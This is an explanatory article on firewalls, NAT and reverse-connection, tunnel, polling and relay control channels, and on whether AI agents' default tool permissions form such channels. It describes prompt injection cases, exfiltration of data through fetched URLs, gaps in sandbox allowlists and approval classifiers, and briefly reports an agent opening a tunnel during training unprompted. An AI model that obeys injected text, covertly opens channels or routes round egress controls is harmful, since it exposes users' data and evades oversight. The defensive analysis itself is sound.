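# Outbound persistent connections and egress policy for AI agents with network tools

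## Firewalls, address translation and the network tools of AI agents

A firewall is a device or program that controls traffic between networks according to a set of rules. It can filter traffic entering a network (ingress) or leaving it (egress), but most firewalls concentrate on ingress. *How NAT traversal works* (APNIC, 2022), by David Anderson, an engineer at the networking company Tailscale, says the most common configuration allows all outbound connections and blocks all inbound ones, perhaps with a few hand-picked exceptions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The common configuration suits an agent less well than it suits an office of people using web browsers, because many of the agent's actions are outbound connections and whatever comes back over them goes to the model as input.

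### One web request, packet by packet

When a laptop in an office requests a web page, the request travels in packets, each labelled with a source address and a destination address. Each address is paired with a port, a number that identifies the program on that machine which should handle the packet. Web servers conventionally use port 80, or 443 for encrypted traffic. Most packets are carried by one of two protocols, TCP or UDP. TCP opens a connection with a three-packet exchange called a handshake, keeps the data in order and closes the connection at the end. UDP sends data without a handshake or a formal ending.

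The laptop starts with a name, such as that of a news site, and looks up the matching numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. This lookup is a short, separate exchange that usually runs over UDP. The laptop then sends its first TCP packet towards the server.

The packet reaches a stateful firewall, which keeps a record of the connections passing through it. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which a machine inside the network, at 192.168.1.100, connects to one outside, at 192.0.2.71. The firewall first checks whether its rules permit the connection. If they do, it adds an entry to its state table with both addresses, both ports and the state "initiated". Once the two machines complete the handshake, the state changes to "established", and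 the firewall passes all later traffic that matches the entry. An attacker can forge a packet whose header marks it as part of an existing connection, but the firewall checks the state table and finds no matching entry.

The laptop's address is also private, meaning that many other networks use the same one internally and no outsider can send a packet to it. Network address translation (NAT), often a function of the same box, lets many such machines share one public address. Srisuresh and Egevang (2001) give an example in *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)*. A packet leaves the inside machine from address 10.0.0.10, port 3017. The NAT device rewrites the source to its own public address, 138.76.28.4, with port 1024, and records the mapping. When a reply arrives at port 1024, the device reverses the substitution and forwards the packet inside. Neither the inside machine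 nor the server needs any modification.

The table below shows the combined effect of the firewall and the NAT device for the laptop. The network's public address, 203.0.113.5, and the stranger's address are invented.

| Event | Source | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop sends its request | 192.168.1.100, port 1030 | 192.0.2.71, port 80 | Firewall checks its rules and adds a line to the state table |
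| Request leaves the office | 203.0.113.5, port 1024 | 192.0.2.71, port 80 | NAT has replaced the source |
| Reply arrives | 192.0.2.71, port 80 | 203.0.113.5, port 1024 | NAT finds the pair and restores the laptop's address |
| Reply reaches the laptop | 192.0.2.71, port 80 | 192.168.1.100, port 1030 | Firewall finds the matching line and lets the packet in |
| A stranger tries to connect | 198.51.100.9, port 50000 | 203.0.113.5, port 1024 | No line matches, and the packet goes no further |

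Guha and colleagues (2008), in *NAT TCP Requirements*, say that a NAT device should wait at least six seconds before answering an unsolicited connection attempt from outside with an error, in case the inside machine is about to open the same connection. The device should send no reply if its security policy forbids one.

NAT by itself is a less dependable barrier than the last row of the table above suggests. In that row, the firewall's state table reliably blocks the unsolicited outside traffic. Audet and Jennings (2007), in *Network Address Translation (NAT) Behavioral Requirements for Unicast UDP*, classify NAT devices by which incoming packets they admit. The loosest kind admits packets from any outside address to a port that an inside machine has recently used. Stricter kinds admit packets only from the address that the inside machine contacted, or only from that address and port. Audet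 and Jennings recommend the loosest behaviour where compatibility with games and calls matters most, and accept that it is less secure. NIST classes NAT as a form of routing and tells organisations not to rely on it for the benefits of a firewall.

### What "blocks inbound" does and does not block

A firewall can block unsolicited connections from outside by checking which side sent the first packet. Woodyatt (2011), in *Recommended Simple Security Capabilities in Customer Premises Equipment*, which covers home and small-office routers, defines a flow as outbound if a machine on the inside sent its first packet. Later packets belong to the same outbound flow whichever way they travel, so a film download counts as outbound although nearly all the data comes in. Woodyatt recommends the same rule for the newer IPv6 addresses, even though these are plentiful enough that a household has no need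 to share one.

Anderson calls connections and direction "a figment of the protocol designer's imagination". He also points out that a basic stateful firewall checks little about a reply. The addresses and ports must match an earlier outgoing packet, and for UDP the firewall checks nothing else. More elaborate firewalls check sequence numbers or examine the application's own protocol, but the basic rule ignores content, so it admits an order to delete a file as readily as a weather report. This is why a reverse connection, one that a controlled machine opens to its controller, can pass through a firewall that blocks every inbound connection.

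Entries in the table expire. UDP has no packet that marks the end of a conversation, so the device removes an entry after a period without traffic. Anderson gives 30 seconds as a common limit, while Audet and Jennings require at least two minutes and recommend five or more. For an established TCP connection, Guha and colleagues set the minimum at 2 hours and 4 minutes, because machines that send keepalive packets on idle connections do so every two hours by default. An inside machine can reset the UDP timer by sending another packet, and Audet and Jennings require devices to allow this. They are more cautious about letting outside packets reset it, since an attacker could then keep the path open indefinitely. The inside machine therefore largely controls how long the path stays open in normal operation.

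Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the content between the laptop and the server, so a firewall along the way can read the addresses and ports but not the page. When the laptop uses a proxy, it connects to the proxy, which opens a separate connection to the server. Some proxies can also decrypt the traffic, inspect it and re-encrypt it before sending it on.

Organisations can still restrict outbound connections. In 2009, *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* already recommended "deny by default", which means blocking all inbound and outbound traffic that the policy does not expressly permit. Older documents often use "egress filtering" in a much narrower sense, to mean blocking outgoing packets that carry a false source address. A network can do this and still let every machine inside it connect to any server on the internet.

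### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is an executable program with defined arguments, such as one that writes a file or sends an email.

In their example, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The agent's runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model a list of messages containing the conversation so far, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a request to a weather service. The runtime parses that text, runs the tool and appends the result to the list. The model then receives the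 longer list and selects the next action, which might be writing the figures to a file. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps.

The model produces text, and the runtime turns some of that text into packets, so the model never accesses the network directly. A firewall treats the weather request like any other program's and lets the reply in because it matches a line in the state table. The runtime then adds the reply to the same list that holds the user's request, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole list. A browser also acts on what it receives, but only within the fixed limits of web code, whereas an agent with a shell, a tool that runs operating-system commands, can act on it in any way the shell permits.

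In the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, the loop can also start without a person present, through an incoming message, a call by another web service or a timer. These agents are in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and has access to files, email and other accounts. An outbound connection at three in the morning may therefore be normal for such a program.

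### Where each tool's traffic starts

A network tool is any tool that generates network traffic when an agent uses it. Some, like web search, exist for that purpose. Others generate traffic as a side effect. For example, a package installer downloads software, and a shell can start any program on the machine that uses the network.

Where a tool runs determines which firewall its traffic crosses. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Tool use with Claude*, distinguishes client tools, which the developer's own application executes, from server tools, which Anthropic executes. Web search and web fetch (retrieving a given page) are server tools. Computer use, in which the model operates a desktop, and functions that developers write themselves are client tools. Anthropic also lists a sandboxed (isolated) container for running code and a connection to remote servers that use the Model Context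 Protocol (MCP), a standard way of attaching outside tools to a model. Other vendors may divide the same tools differently.

| Network tool | Where the traffic to the outside starts |
|---|---|
| Web search and web fetch, as server tools | The model provider's machines |
| Code in a container hosted by the provider | The provider's machines, if the container has network access |
| Browser or computer use | The machine that runs the browser or desktop |
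| Shell and package installer | The machine or sandbox in which the command runs |
| Function written by the developer | The machine that runs the developer's application |
| Remote tool server | First the software that calls the tool server, then the tool server itself |

With a server tool, the user's firewall handles one encrypted connection, to the model provider. The request to the weather site starts in the provider's data centre, where the user's rules have no effect. There may be several such requests, because Anthropic runs server tools in a loop on its own side, so the model can search, read the results and search again before anything returns to the developer's application. A company could therefore restrict its machines to a single permitted destination and still have an agent that reads pages from all over the web. Transitive reach is the term for what an agent can reach through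 a permitted service that has wider network access.

Traffic from a shell, by contrast, starts inside the user's network or sandbox, so any rules set there apply to it in full.

### Three sources of trouble

Unwanted traffic from an agent can have quite different causes, which look alike in a firewall's log.

An outsider may be steering the agent through prompt injection, in which the agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. A line on the weather page might direct the agent to send the user's files to some address, and the runtime would add that line to the message list along with the temperatures. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, one of them built with security as a primary aim, and found that all four feed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. The runtimes usually include written warnings against injected instructions,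 but these warnings are only text for the model. No mechanism enforces them, and later text can override them.

An agent may also exceed its instructions with no outsider involved. Suppose the weather service refuses the connection, and the agent, still working on the spreadsheet, sends the request through a third-party service that nobody approved. A filter or defender checking what the agent read will find no hostile text, but the unapproved path exists and others might use it later.

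Misconfiguration can happen without any bad decision by a model. An administrator may leave all outbound traffic open because that was the default, or give a sandbox the same network access as the laptop it runs on. Some home routers have a feature that lets any program inside the network request an open port automatically. Most vendors ship it switched off because, as *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* notes, it allows untrusted applications to alter the firewall's policy. Woodyatt assumes that most home and small-office devices will always keep their factory settings, which makes those settings important. Pirch and colleagues conclude that running the agents they tested securely requires detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Few people who install an assistant to manage their calendar will have that knowledge or attempt that configuration.

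## How an outbound connection becomes remote control

To control a machine remotely, someone must send it instructions and receive the results. Many administrators have relied on firewalls that block inbound connections to stop outsiders from connecting to a machine and sending it instructions. *Know Your Enemy Lite* (2008), by the Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that studies attackers' tools, described criminal networks that got around this block by having the infected machine open the connection itself.

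### Listening and calling out

A remotely controlled machine can either wait for its controller to connect or open the connection to the controller itself. When the connection gives the controller a shell on the machine, *Overview of reverse shell techniques* (Bucher and Bernát, 2025) calls the first method a bind shell and the second a reverse shell.

Suppose a program on the office laptop from the earlier example listens for commands from a controller. The controller's first packet has to go to the office's public address, where neither the NAT device nor the firewall has a matching entry. Unless an administrator opens a port, the program never receives anything.

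Now suppose the program opens the connection. The laptop sends the first packet to a server that the controller runs on a public address, using the port for encrypted web traffic. The firewall and the NAT device treat this packet like any web request and let the controller's reply back in. The reply might contain an order to list the files in a folder, and the laptop then sends the list back over the same connection. In networking terms, the controller is the server and the laptop is the client, and the firewall's log will show them that way.

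An outbound connection does not help an attacker who has no program on the machine, because something inside must send the first packet. Bucher and Bernát assume that the attacker has already placed a program there, for example by exploiting a software flaw or deceiving a user. The method also exposes the controller, because the victim's logs record the address of the controller's server.

The Honeynet Project linked the spread of malware that connects outward to households' move from dial-up to broadband with NAT routers. Earlier malware turned infected machines into proxies that listened on a random port and called home only to report their address. Criminals collected these addresses into lists, and their customers connected to the machines from outside. NAT routers blocked customers from reaching many of these machines, which gave the criminals a reason to have the machines connect out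 instead. The Honeynet Project also blamed the method's growth on the many networks that did not enforce strong egress policies.

### A connection held open

The simplest channel is a single TCP connection that the inside machine opens and both ends keep open. The outside machine sends instructions over it and the inside machine sends back output, in any format the two share. The firewall records the connection as a single entry in the state "established". The connection ends when either side closes it, when a machine restarts, when the network fails, or when the firewall or NAT device deletes its entry after a long idle period.

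How long a connection can stay idle before a device drops it depends on the protocol and the stage of the connection. The table below compares the timeouts in the standards for NAT devices with those reported by other sources.

| Type of entry | Shortest idle time the standard allows | Reported in practice |
|---|---|---|
| UDP | 2 minutes, with 5 or more recommended | Can expire after 30 seconds |
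| TCP, established | 2 hours 4 minutes | No evidence that most devices follow the standard |
| TCP, opening or closing | 4 minutes | 4 minutes by default in one product |

Guha and colleagues based the long TCP value on the two-hour default for keep-alives, the small packets a machine sends to check that the other end is still there. They added four minutes so that a packet already on its way has time to cross the NAT device. They acknowledge that no fixed limit suits every program, because an established TCP connection can stay silent indefinitely and still be in use. A NAT device may instead test an idle connection by sending its own keep-alive.

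Kühlewind and Trammell (2022), in *Applicability of the QUIC Transport Protocol*, found no evidence in the literature that manufacturers had widely adopted the 124-minute value. For UDP, they cite a 2010 study whose finding matches Anderson's figure of 30 seconds. Some products do use the TCP standard's exact values. NFWare's *Timeouts*, part of the manual for a commercial NAT product, gives defaults of 7,440 seconds (124 minutes) for established connections and 240 seconds for connections still being opened. A program that must work on unfamiliar networks therefore has to plan for the shorter values.

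Keeping an idle connection open takes little traffic. One keep-alive packet every 30 seconds comes to 2,880 a day, and one every two hours comes to 12. A network device may drop a connection's entry without notifying either end, and the fault then shows only when one end next sends something. Programs that hold connections open commonly reconnect when a keep-alive goes unanswered.

These timers expire after a period without traffic, regardless of the connection's age. Administrators can adjust them, but a shorter timer mostly makes a well-written program send keep-alives more often. It reliably removes only connections that no program is keeping alive.

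QUIC, the transport protocol that carries HTTP/3 over UDP, makes the firewall's entry matter even less. Each QUIC connection has its own identifier, so it can survive when a NAT device forgets the old mapping and assigns a new port. Kühlewind and Trammell add that this works only if the side that sends first after the gap can still reach the other at a known address. A machine behind a firewall therefore normally has to send first. Instead of sending keep-alives, the client can also resume an earlier session when it has something to send, in some cases including data in its first packets. Since QUIC encrypts most of its control information, a firewall on the path can read little beyond the UDP header. *QASM* (2026) proposes a way for firewalls and similar devices to keep track of a QUIC connection when its address changes, which they cannot otherwise do reliably.

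### A tunnel that carries other connections back inside

A tunnel is a connection that carries other connections. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. Its entry *Protocol Tunneling* (2020) defines the technique as enclosing one protocol inside another, which can hide traffic from a filter or give access to systems that would otherwise be unreachable.

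In one malware sample the Honeynet Project studied, an infected machine behind a NAT device opened a lasting TCP connection to its controller and registered itself. The controller then sent requests over that connection, each naming a destination. For each request, the infected machine opened a new connection to the destination, reported success and passed data back and forth. The criminals mainly used this to send spam through other people's computers, but the destination could also be a private machine on the victim's network, such as a file server with no public address.

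An inbound block is meant to stop outsiders from starting connections to machines inside the network. A tunnel lets one outsider start them anyway for as long as the outer connection lasts. The firewall at the edge of the network logs the tunnel as a single outbound connection. Inner connections to machines on the same network may never cross that firewall, and if they cross an internal one, it will log them as coming from the laptop. Connections that go back out to the internet also appear to come from the laptop. The Honeynet Project warned that investigators could mistake the owner of an infected machine for the attacker and miss the person controlling it.

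When a tunnel's outer connection ends, every connection inside it fails at the same moment, so a defender who has identified the outer connection can end them all by closing it. Blocking it by port number is less dependable, because the sample tried one commonly permitted port after another until a connection succeeded. The Honeynet Project recommended a policy listing the applications and protocols that people need for their work, enforced by inspecting the traffic itself.

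AI agents have been at both ends of tunnels. MITRE ATT&CK now lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker, working from the controlling end, instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reach the victims' machines through encrypted tunnels. Another agent, ROME, opened a tunnel from inside the network during its own training, without being instructed to.

### Polling over ordinary web requests

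HTTP, the web's basic protocol, does not let a server contact a client or send it an unrequested response. Programs that need updates from a server must therefore ask for them. *Known Issues and Best Practices for the Use of Long Polling* (Loreto, Saint-Andre and colleagues, 2011) describes the traditional method, short polling, in which the client sends a request at regular intervals and the server returns an empty response if it has nothing new.

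Polling works the same way when it is used as a control channel. The inside machine requests instructions from the controller's server. Most responses are empty, but occasionally one contains an instruction. The machine carries it out and sends the result in another web request. The firewall records a series of short outbound connections, each of which carries a small exchange and closes normally.

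Suppose the machine asks every 5 seconds and opens a new connection each time. It makes 17,280 requests a day. An order that the controller posts at a random moment waits 2.5 seconds on average for the next request, and at most 5 seconds, so the machine seems to respond almost at once to the person giving the orders. Yet if each exchange takes a tenth of a second, a connection is open for only about 29 minutes a day, or 2 per cent of the time.

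A program that polls every *T* seconds makes 86,400 ÷ *T* requests a day and delays a command by *T* ÷ 2 seconds on average, plus network transit time. A controller that can tolerate long delays therefore needs very few requests.

| Method | Requests per day while idle | Average wait for an order |
|---|---|---|
| Poll every second | 86,400 | 0.5 seconds |
| Poll every 5 seconds | 17,280 | 2.5 seconds |
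| Poll every minute | 1,440 | 30 seconds |
| Poll every hour | 24 | 30 minutes |
| Long poll, 30-second timeout | 2,880 | Close to one trip across the network |
| Long poll, 120-second timeout | 720 | Close to one trip across the network |

Long polling, in the last two rows, removes most of the wait. The client sends a request, and the server holds that request open until it has something to deliver or a time limit passes. The client usually sends a new request as soon as the response arrives, so the server almost always has one open. But if the server has just responded, its next message must wait for the client's next request, and the delay can exceed three trips across the network.

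Loreto and colleagues found that a 30-second time limit is generally safe for long polling, and they reported successful experiments with limits as high as 120 seconds. Browsers by default wait 300 seconds for a response, but many networks contain proxies or servers that time out sooner. With a 30-second limit, an idle client that uses long polling sends a sixth as many requests as one that polls every 5 seconds, and it still receives orders faster.

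Loreto and colleagues point out that HTTP has no signal for long polling, so proxies and other intermediaries treat each long poll as an ordinary request with a slow response. They also describe streaming, in which the server keeps adding to a response without ever finishing it. A proxy is allowed to collect a whole response before passing it on, which breaks streaming. Short and long polling still work through such a proxy because every response is complete.

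Polling is also hard to interrupt, because if one connection is closed, the next request opens another. Bucher and Bernát note that a polling program can keep running while its controller is offline, so the controller can return later without touching the machine again. Polling continues until the program stops, its instructions end the polling, or a filter blocks the destination. A defender can look for the regular rhythm of the requests, but has to distinguish them from those of mail programs and chat windows that also check for messages every few seconds.

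### A relay through a legitimate third-party service

In all the channels described so far, the inside machine connects to the controller's own server, so a defender can block that server's address once somebody identifies it. A relay keeps that address out of the victim's traffic. The controller leaves instructions on a service that both sides can reach, and the inside machine collects them and leaves its results there. Both sides connect outward, so each can be behind a firewall that blocks all inbound connections.

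MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* lists ways the machine might send results back, such as posting a comment on a forum, updating a shared document or proposing a change to a software project. The group Turla has used Pastebin, Dropbox and GitHub for such communications, according to ATT&CK's general entry on web services. A firewall would record only an encrypted connection to a service that employees may use every day. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, describes the trace this leaves as outbound internet web traffic.

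The inside machine still has to check the relay for new instructions, so relays often work with polling. A relayed channel ends when the service closes the account or deletes the material, or when the network blocks the service, which may also stop work that depends on it. MITRE suggests using a web proxy to enforce a policy on which outside services people may use.

Relays are also an accepted part of ordinary networking. Audet and Jennings mention relays for calls and games as a last resort when two machines behind NAT devices cannot reach each other directly. In the APNIC article, Anderson describes how Tailscale's coordination server and relay servers help customers' machines find each other, and he recalls using chat messages for the same purpose. This kind of side channel can take a few seconds to deliver a message and needs to carry only a few thousand bytes in total. Written instructions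 are equally small, so a channel that carries very little data can still give someone a great deal of control.

### Renewal without a lasting connection

A firewall that closed every connection after 60 seconds would interrupt large downloads and video calls but leave the control channel usable. A program using a held-open connection or a tunnel would reconnect every minute, 1,440 times a day, and the firewall would permit each new connection under the same rule as the first. A short poll would finish long before the limit, and a 30-second long poll would fit inside it.

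The channel persists because a program inside the network keeps renewing it. The program either holds a connection open with keep-alives and reconnects occasionally, or polls by sending one request after another. A defender who lists only the connections open at one moment can therefore miss an active channel, and one who counts only long connections can miss a polling channel for days. Security specialists also use "persistence" to mean malware's ability to survive a restart, but a program without that ability can still maintain a persistent channel until the machine restarts.

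### How MITRE ATT&CK classifies the four forms

ATT&CK groups all of these forms under command and control, its heading for how attackers communicate with machines they have taken over. The table lists the nearest category for each form and has another row for remote-support software misused by attackers.

| Form | Nearest ATT&CK category | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Connection held open directly over TCP or UDP | Non-Application Layer Protocol | T1095 |
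| Tunnel | Protocol Tunneling | T1572 |
| Polling over web requests | Application Layer Protocol: Web Protocols | T1071.001 |
| Relay | Web Service: Bidirectional Communication or One-Way Communication | T1102.002, T1102.003 |
| Misused remote-support software | Remote Access Tools | T1219 |

MITRE ATT&CK sorts command-and-control techniques mostly by the protocol or service that carries the messages, so its categories only loosely match the idea of a persistent channel. Its *Non-Application Layer Protocol* category includes both an intrusion that used a reverse shell over TCP and Derusbi, malware that listens on a port. Blocking inbound connections affects these two very differently, because the reverse shell calls out while Derusbi waits for a connection. A single channel can also fit several categories, as when a machine polls a relay over the web. The categories are useful for looking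 up known cases and defences, but they are not enough to decide whether a particular set of permissions amounts to a persistent channel.

### Four conditions for a persistent channel

Answering that question requires a test that works for any protocol. One way to build it is to ask what a defender could remove to break every form described above. In the list below, the operator is the person or organisation responsible for the machine.

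1. Data can leave the machine for a party that the operator does not control.
2. Data from that party can come back.
3. Something inside acts on what comes back.
4. The machine can hold or renew the link without fresh permission.

If no data can leave, the inside machine cannot send the first packet, so a stateful firewall has no entry in its connection table for a reply to match. But very little outbound data is enough to open a connection. Even a request to read a web page sends out the page's address, and the program making the request may be able to choose what that address contains.

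If data can leave a machine but nothing can return, the machine can leak secrets, but nobody outside can steer it through that link. Instructions and output can also take different paths. MITRE ATT&CK describes a one-way variant in which instructions arrive through a web service and the machine sends its output through another channel or sends none at all. If it sends none, an attacker still has remote control without a full persistent channel, and could order the machine to delete files but would not learn whether it had. If the output leaves through another channel, a defender who examines each connection separately may see one that only reads and another that only writes, and miss that together they form a two-way channel.

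Data that comes back over an outbound connection gives the sender no control unless something acts on it. A browser tab that reloads a news page every minute sends and receives data with nobody present, but it only displays the text and runs the page's code within limits the browser sets. If a program on the same machine treated that text as instructions, the same traffic would become a control channel. How much control the sender gained would depend on what the program could do.

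The last condition depends on who must agree, and when. If a support tool requires the user to accept each session, the technician loses access when the user declines. With a firewall rule that allows all outbound web traffic, someone gave permission once, probably with browsers in mind, and every later poll relies on that permission. Reconnecting after a failure requires no new permission either.

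### Lawful uses of the same arrangement

Many ordinary products meet most or all of these conditions. A company that manages computers in a hundred branch offices will usually find it simpler to have each computer connect to a central server than to open a port on every office's router. Anderson describes virtual private networks built this way, with firewalled machines connecting to a hub. Web chat has used long polling since the early 2000s, when the XMPP Standards Foundation developed BOSH, which imitates a lasting TCP connection through a series of web requests. Self-updating programs regularly request new code from the maker's server and install what it returns.

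Attackers use some of the same tools. The tunnelling entry in ATT&CK includes ngrok and frp, which developers use to reach services behind a firewall or NAT device. It also reports that the criminal group Scattered Spider installed ngrok and Teleport, another remote-access product, during intrusions. Finding one of these programs on a machine therefore does not prove that an attacker installed it.

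When a company's computers connect to a server that the company runs, the first condition fails because the operator controls both ends. An outside support firm with permanent access can meet all four conditions, which makes its connection a persistent channel in the full sense. The operator accepts this connection knowing who is at the other end and how to withdraw the access. If an intruder steals the support firm's password, the connections in the firewall's log may look the same as before.

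## Whether the default permissions of agent tools give the same channel

An agent's ordinary access amounts to a persistent channel if it meets the same four conditions as before: data can leave for a party the operator does not control, data can come back, something inside acts on the returned data, and the link can continue without fresh permission. An intruder who wants such a channel into an office laptop first has to get a program onto it, but a laptop that runs an AI agent already has a program that collects outside text and may act on it.

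The table below gives a verdict for each common kind of access. It assumes an agent that works without a person approving each step.

| Access | Can data reach an outsider? | Can an outsider's data come back? | Persistent channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only, from a stored index | No, queries go to the search provider | Yes, once the index includes it | No, though an outsider can still influence the agent |
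| Web fetch, any address | Yes, inside the address | Yes | Yes, but a narrow one that lasts as long as the session |
| Browser | Yes, also through forms and signed-in accounts | Yes | Yes, and wider than fetch |
| Shell with open egress | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full, and it can outlast the agent |
| Shell with a package registry only | Only if the agent can publish packages | Yes, as code | No, but outside code gets in |
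| Remote tool server | Yes, if an outsider runs it or reads what it sends | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Messaging or remote control | Yes, through a relay | Yes | Yes, by design, with the user as controller |

### The agent loop in place of an implant

An implant is an attacker's program on a victim's machine that maintains a connection to the attacker's controller and carries out the orders it receives. An agent's runtime can do both without modification. If a tool result contains an instruction and the model follows it, the runtime executes the resulting tool call with the same permissions as any other. A scan for malicious programs may find nothing, because the only program involved is the one the user installed.

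In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, a user asks Codex to fix a bug described in a report on GitHub. The report contains a short script and a request to run it and provide the output. Codex runs the script, which sends the description of the latest code change to an attacker's server.

An implant executes every command it receives, whereas a model may ignore an instruction that it finds in a web page. The third condition therefore holds only some of the time, but the chance that an agent follows a planted instruction at least once grows each time it returns to the source. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of following the instruction each time it reads the page, and the agent reads the page once an hour. If the readings are independent, the chance that the model has followed it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about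 21 per cent, after a day and about 82 per cent after a week. Real readings are not independent, because a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore the same text again, but the attacker can change the text between readings.

The fourth condition depends more on settings than on the model. In Pirch and colleagues' algorithm for OpenClaw-style agents, the step limit applies only within a single task. The outer loop that waits for the next message or timer has no limit, so a timer can start another task without anyone's approval.

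Other products, such as Claude Code with its sandbox on, ask the user the first time a command needs a new domain. According to Anthropic, answering "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" saves it for future sessions too. Later connections to the host rely on that answer, just as later polls rely on an old firewall rule.

Some products let a second model answer permission requests instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the list of hosts that a command needs, and its approval lasts only while that command runs. Codex has an optional reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that this agent checks requests for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions, and that an action does not run if the review itself fails. Each request gets a fresh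 decision under these arrangements, but the value of that decision depends on whether the text that misled the first model also misleads the second.

### Search and web fetch

An agent that can only search sends queries to a search provider and receives text from pages that strangers wrote. An instruction planted in a page can reach the model this way, but the page's author does not see the agent's queries. By default, Codex takes its search results from an index that OpenAI maintains and does not load live pages, so an outsider who changes a page has to wait for the index to pick up the change. Search of this kind fails the first condition, so it is not a persistent channel. Codex defaults to live results when the user runs it with full access.

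A web-fetch tool contacts the site directly, and the address it requests can contain text that the model chose. Restricting the tool to reading does not prevent this. Codex's cloud version has a setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods for retrieving information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the server still receives the address in a GET request. Fifty requests with 1,000-character addresses can carry 50,000 characters, far more than a set of passwords. The server's reply can contain the next instruction. A fetch tool that lets the model choose any address therefore meets all four conditions for as long as the loop runs. If the tool retrieves only addresses supplied by the user, the model cannot put data in them.

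A fetch tool is not a shell, and calling both of them channels can hide the most important difference between them. If an agent has only a fetch tool, an outsider could make it read other pages, reveal what is in its message list and mislead the user, but could not make it run a program or delete a file. If the fetch tool runs on the model provider's machines, it also cannot reach private addresses on the user's network.

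The objection fails once the agent has other tools, because the model chooses among all of them based on a single message list. An instruction that arrives through web fetch can lead the model to run a shell command, and the model can then include the command's output in the address of its next fetch. The shell needs no network access for this. According to Claude Code's documentation, the sandbox's list of allowed domains applies to shell commands but not to the fetch tool, which follows separate permission rules. An administrator who tested only the shell would find it locked down, even though the agent could still send the output of shell commands to any address the fetch tool is permitted to reach.

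### Browsers

A browser can do everything a fetch tool does, and it can also fill in forms, upload files and use accounts the user is already signed in to. A website generally cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. An outsider who steers the agent could therefore send data out through the user's webmail, a site that the network has good reason to allow.

Scripts in a web page can also keep a connection open while the model is idle. Data that arrives over it doesn't affect the agent until the model next reads the page, so the third condition still depends on the loop.

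Which filter applies depends on where the browser runs. With Anthropic's computer use, Claude operates applications on the user's desktop, outside the sandbox, and the user approves each application through a prompt. Docker's *Policies*, which documents the company's sandboxes for agents, describes how a process inside a sandbox can request that the browser outside it open a web page. Docker checks the address against the sandbox's network policy before the browser opens it, which covers requests that a filter on the sandbox's own connections would miss.

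### Shells, open and restricted

A shell with open egress most closely matches conventional remote control. A single command can start a program that holds a connection open or polls a server. Once the program is running, the channel behaves like the reverse connections in the previous section and no longer depends on whether the model follows instructions.

Some products give agents this channel by default. Cursor's *Security & Network* says that the company's cloud agents, which write and test code on hosted machines, have internet access by default and run every terminal command automatically. Its foreground agent asks the user to approve each command. Cursor warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make a cloud agent upload code to a malicious website. Under these defaults, the cloud agent meets all four conditions without any misconfiguration.

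Limiting the shell to a package registry, a public store of downloadable software, changes the result. Installing a package can run its author's code, so outside material can enter and act without any decision by the model. Getting data out is harder. The registry's operator sees which packages the machine requests, but a package's author usually learns little beyond download totals. A shell that can only download from a registry therefore fails the first condition. If the machine also holds a credential for publishing packages, it can send data out through the registry, which completes the channel.

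Product presets for installing software often allow much more than package registries. The "Common dependencies" list for Codex's cloud version has about 70 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com. Docker warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com gives access to everything on it, including user-posted content. Any service where strangers can post and the agent can reply may work as a relay between them.

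Anthropic's published default list of allowed domains for Claude Code's cloud sessions also goes beyond code. It includes every subdomain of Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage. Cursor advises its customers against a much narrower wildcard, for Amazon storage in a single region, because a hijacked agent could then send data to any Amazon customer's storage there. Claude Code users can replace the default list with exact hosts.

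Anthropic restricts GitHub more tightly than the list alone would. GitHub traffic from its hosted sessions goes through a separate proxy, which serves programmatic requests only for the repositories attached to the session. Claude can still read reports and post comments in those repositories. If one of them is public and accepts comments from strangers, a stranger can post text there for Claude to read, and can read what Claude posts.

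### Remote tool servers

A remote tool server is meant to connect the agent to an outside party. If another company runs it, that company can receive data and return instructions for as long as the agent keeps calling the server, which meets all four conditions. If the agent's operator runs the server and it handles only internal records, it does not meet the first condition.

Many cases fall between these two. For example, a company may run its own customer support tool server that returns messages written by customers and sends them replies. The customer is then an outsider who can write to the agent and receive replies, although the company owns every machine in the path except the customer's.

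Network filters often do not cover MCP traffic. GitHub states that the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent does not apply to MCP servers. Local MCP servers in Claude Code run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to MCP services that the user has connected goes through Anthropic's servers, so those services remain reachable even when they are not on the session's allowlist. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises customers to configure network access based on where each tool connection runs.

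Approval prompts offer some protection, but they may rely on the server labelling its tools accurately. Codex always asks for approval before a tool call labelled destructive. A malicious server could leave out the label, and a harmful request can also look like a read. For instance, a search of customer records sends the search terms to whoever runs the server.

### Links that let a user steer an agent from elsewhere

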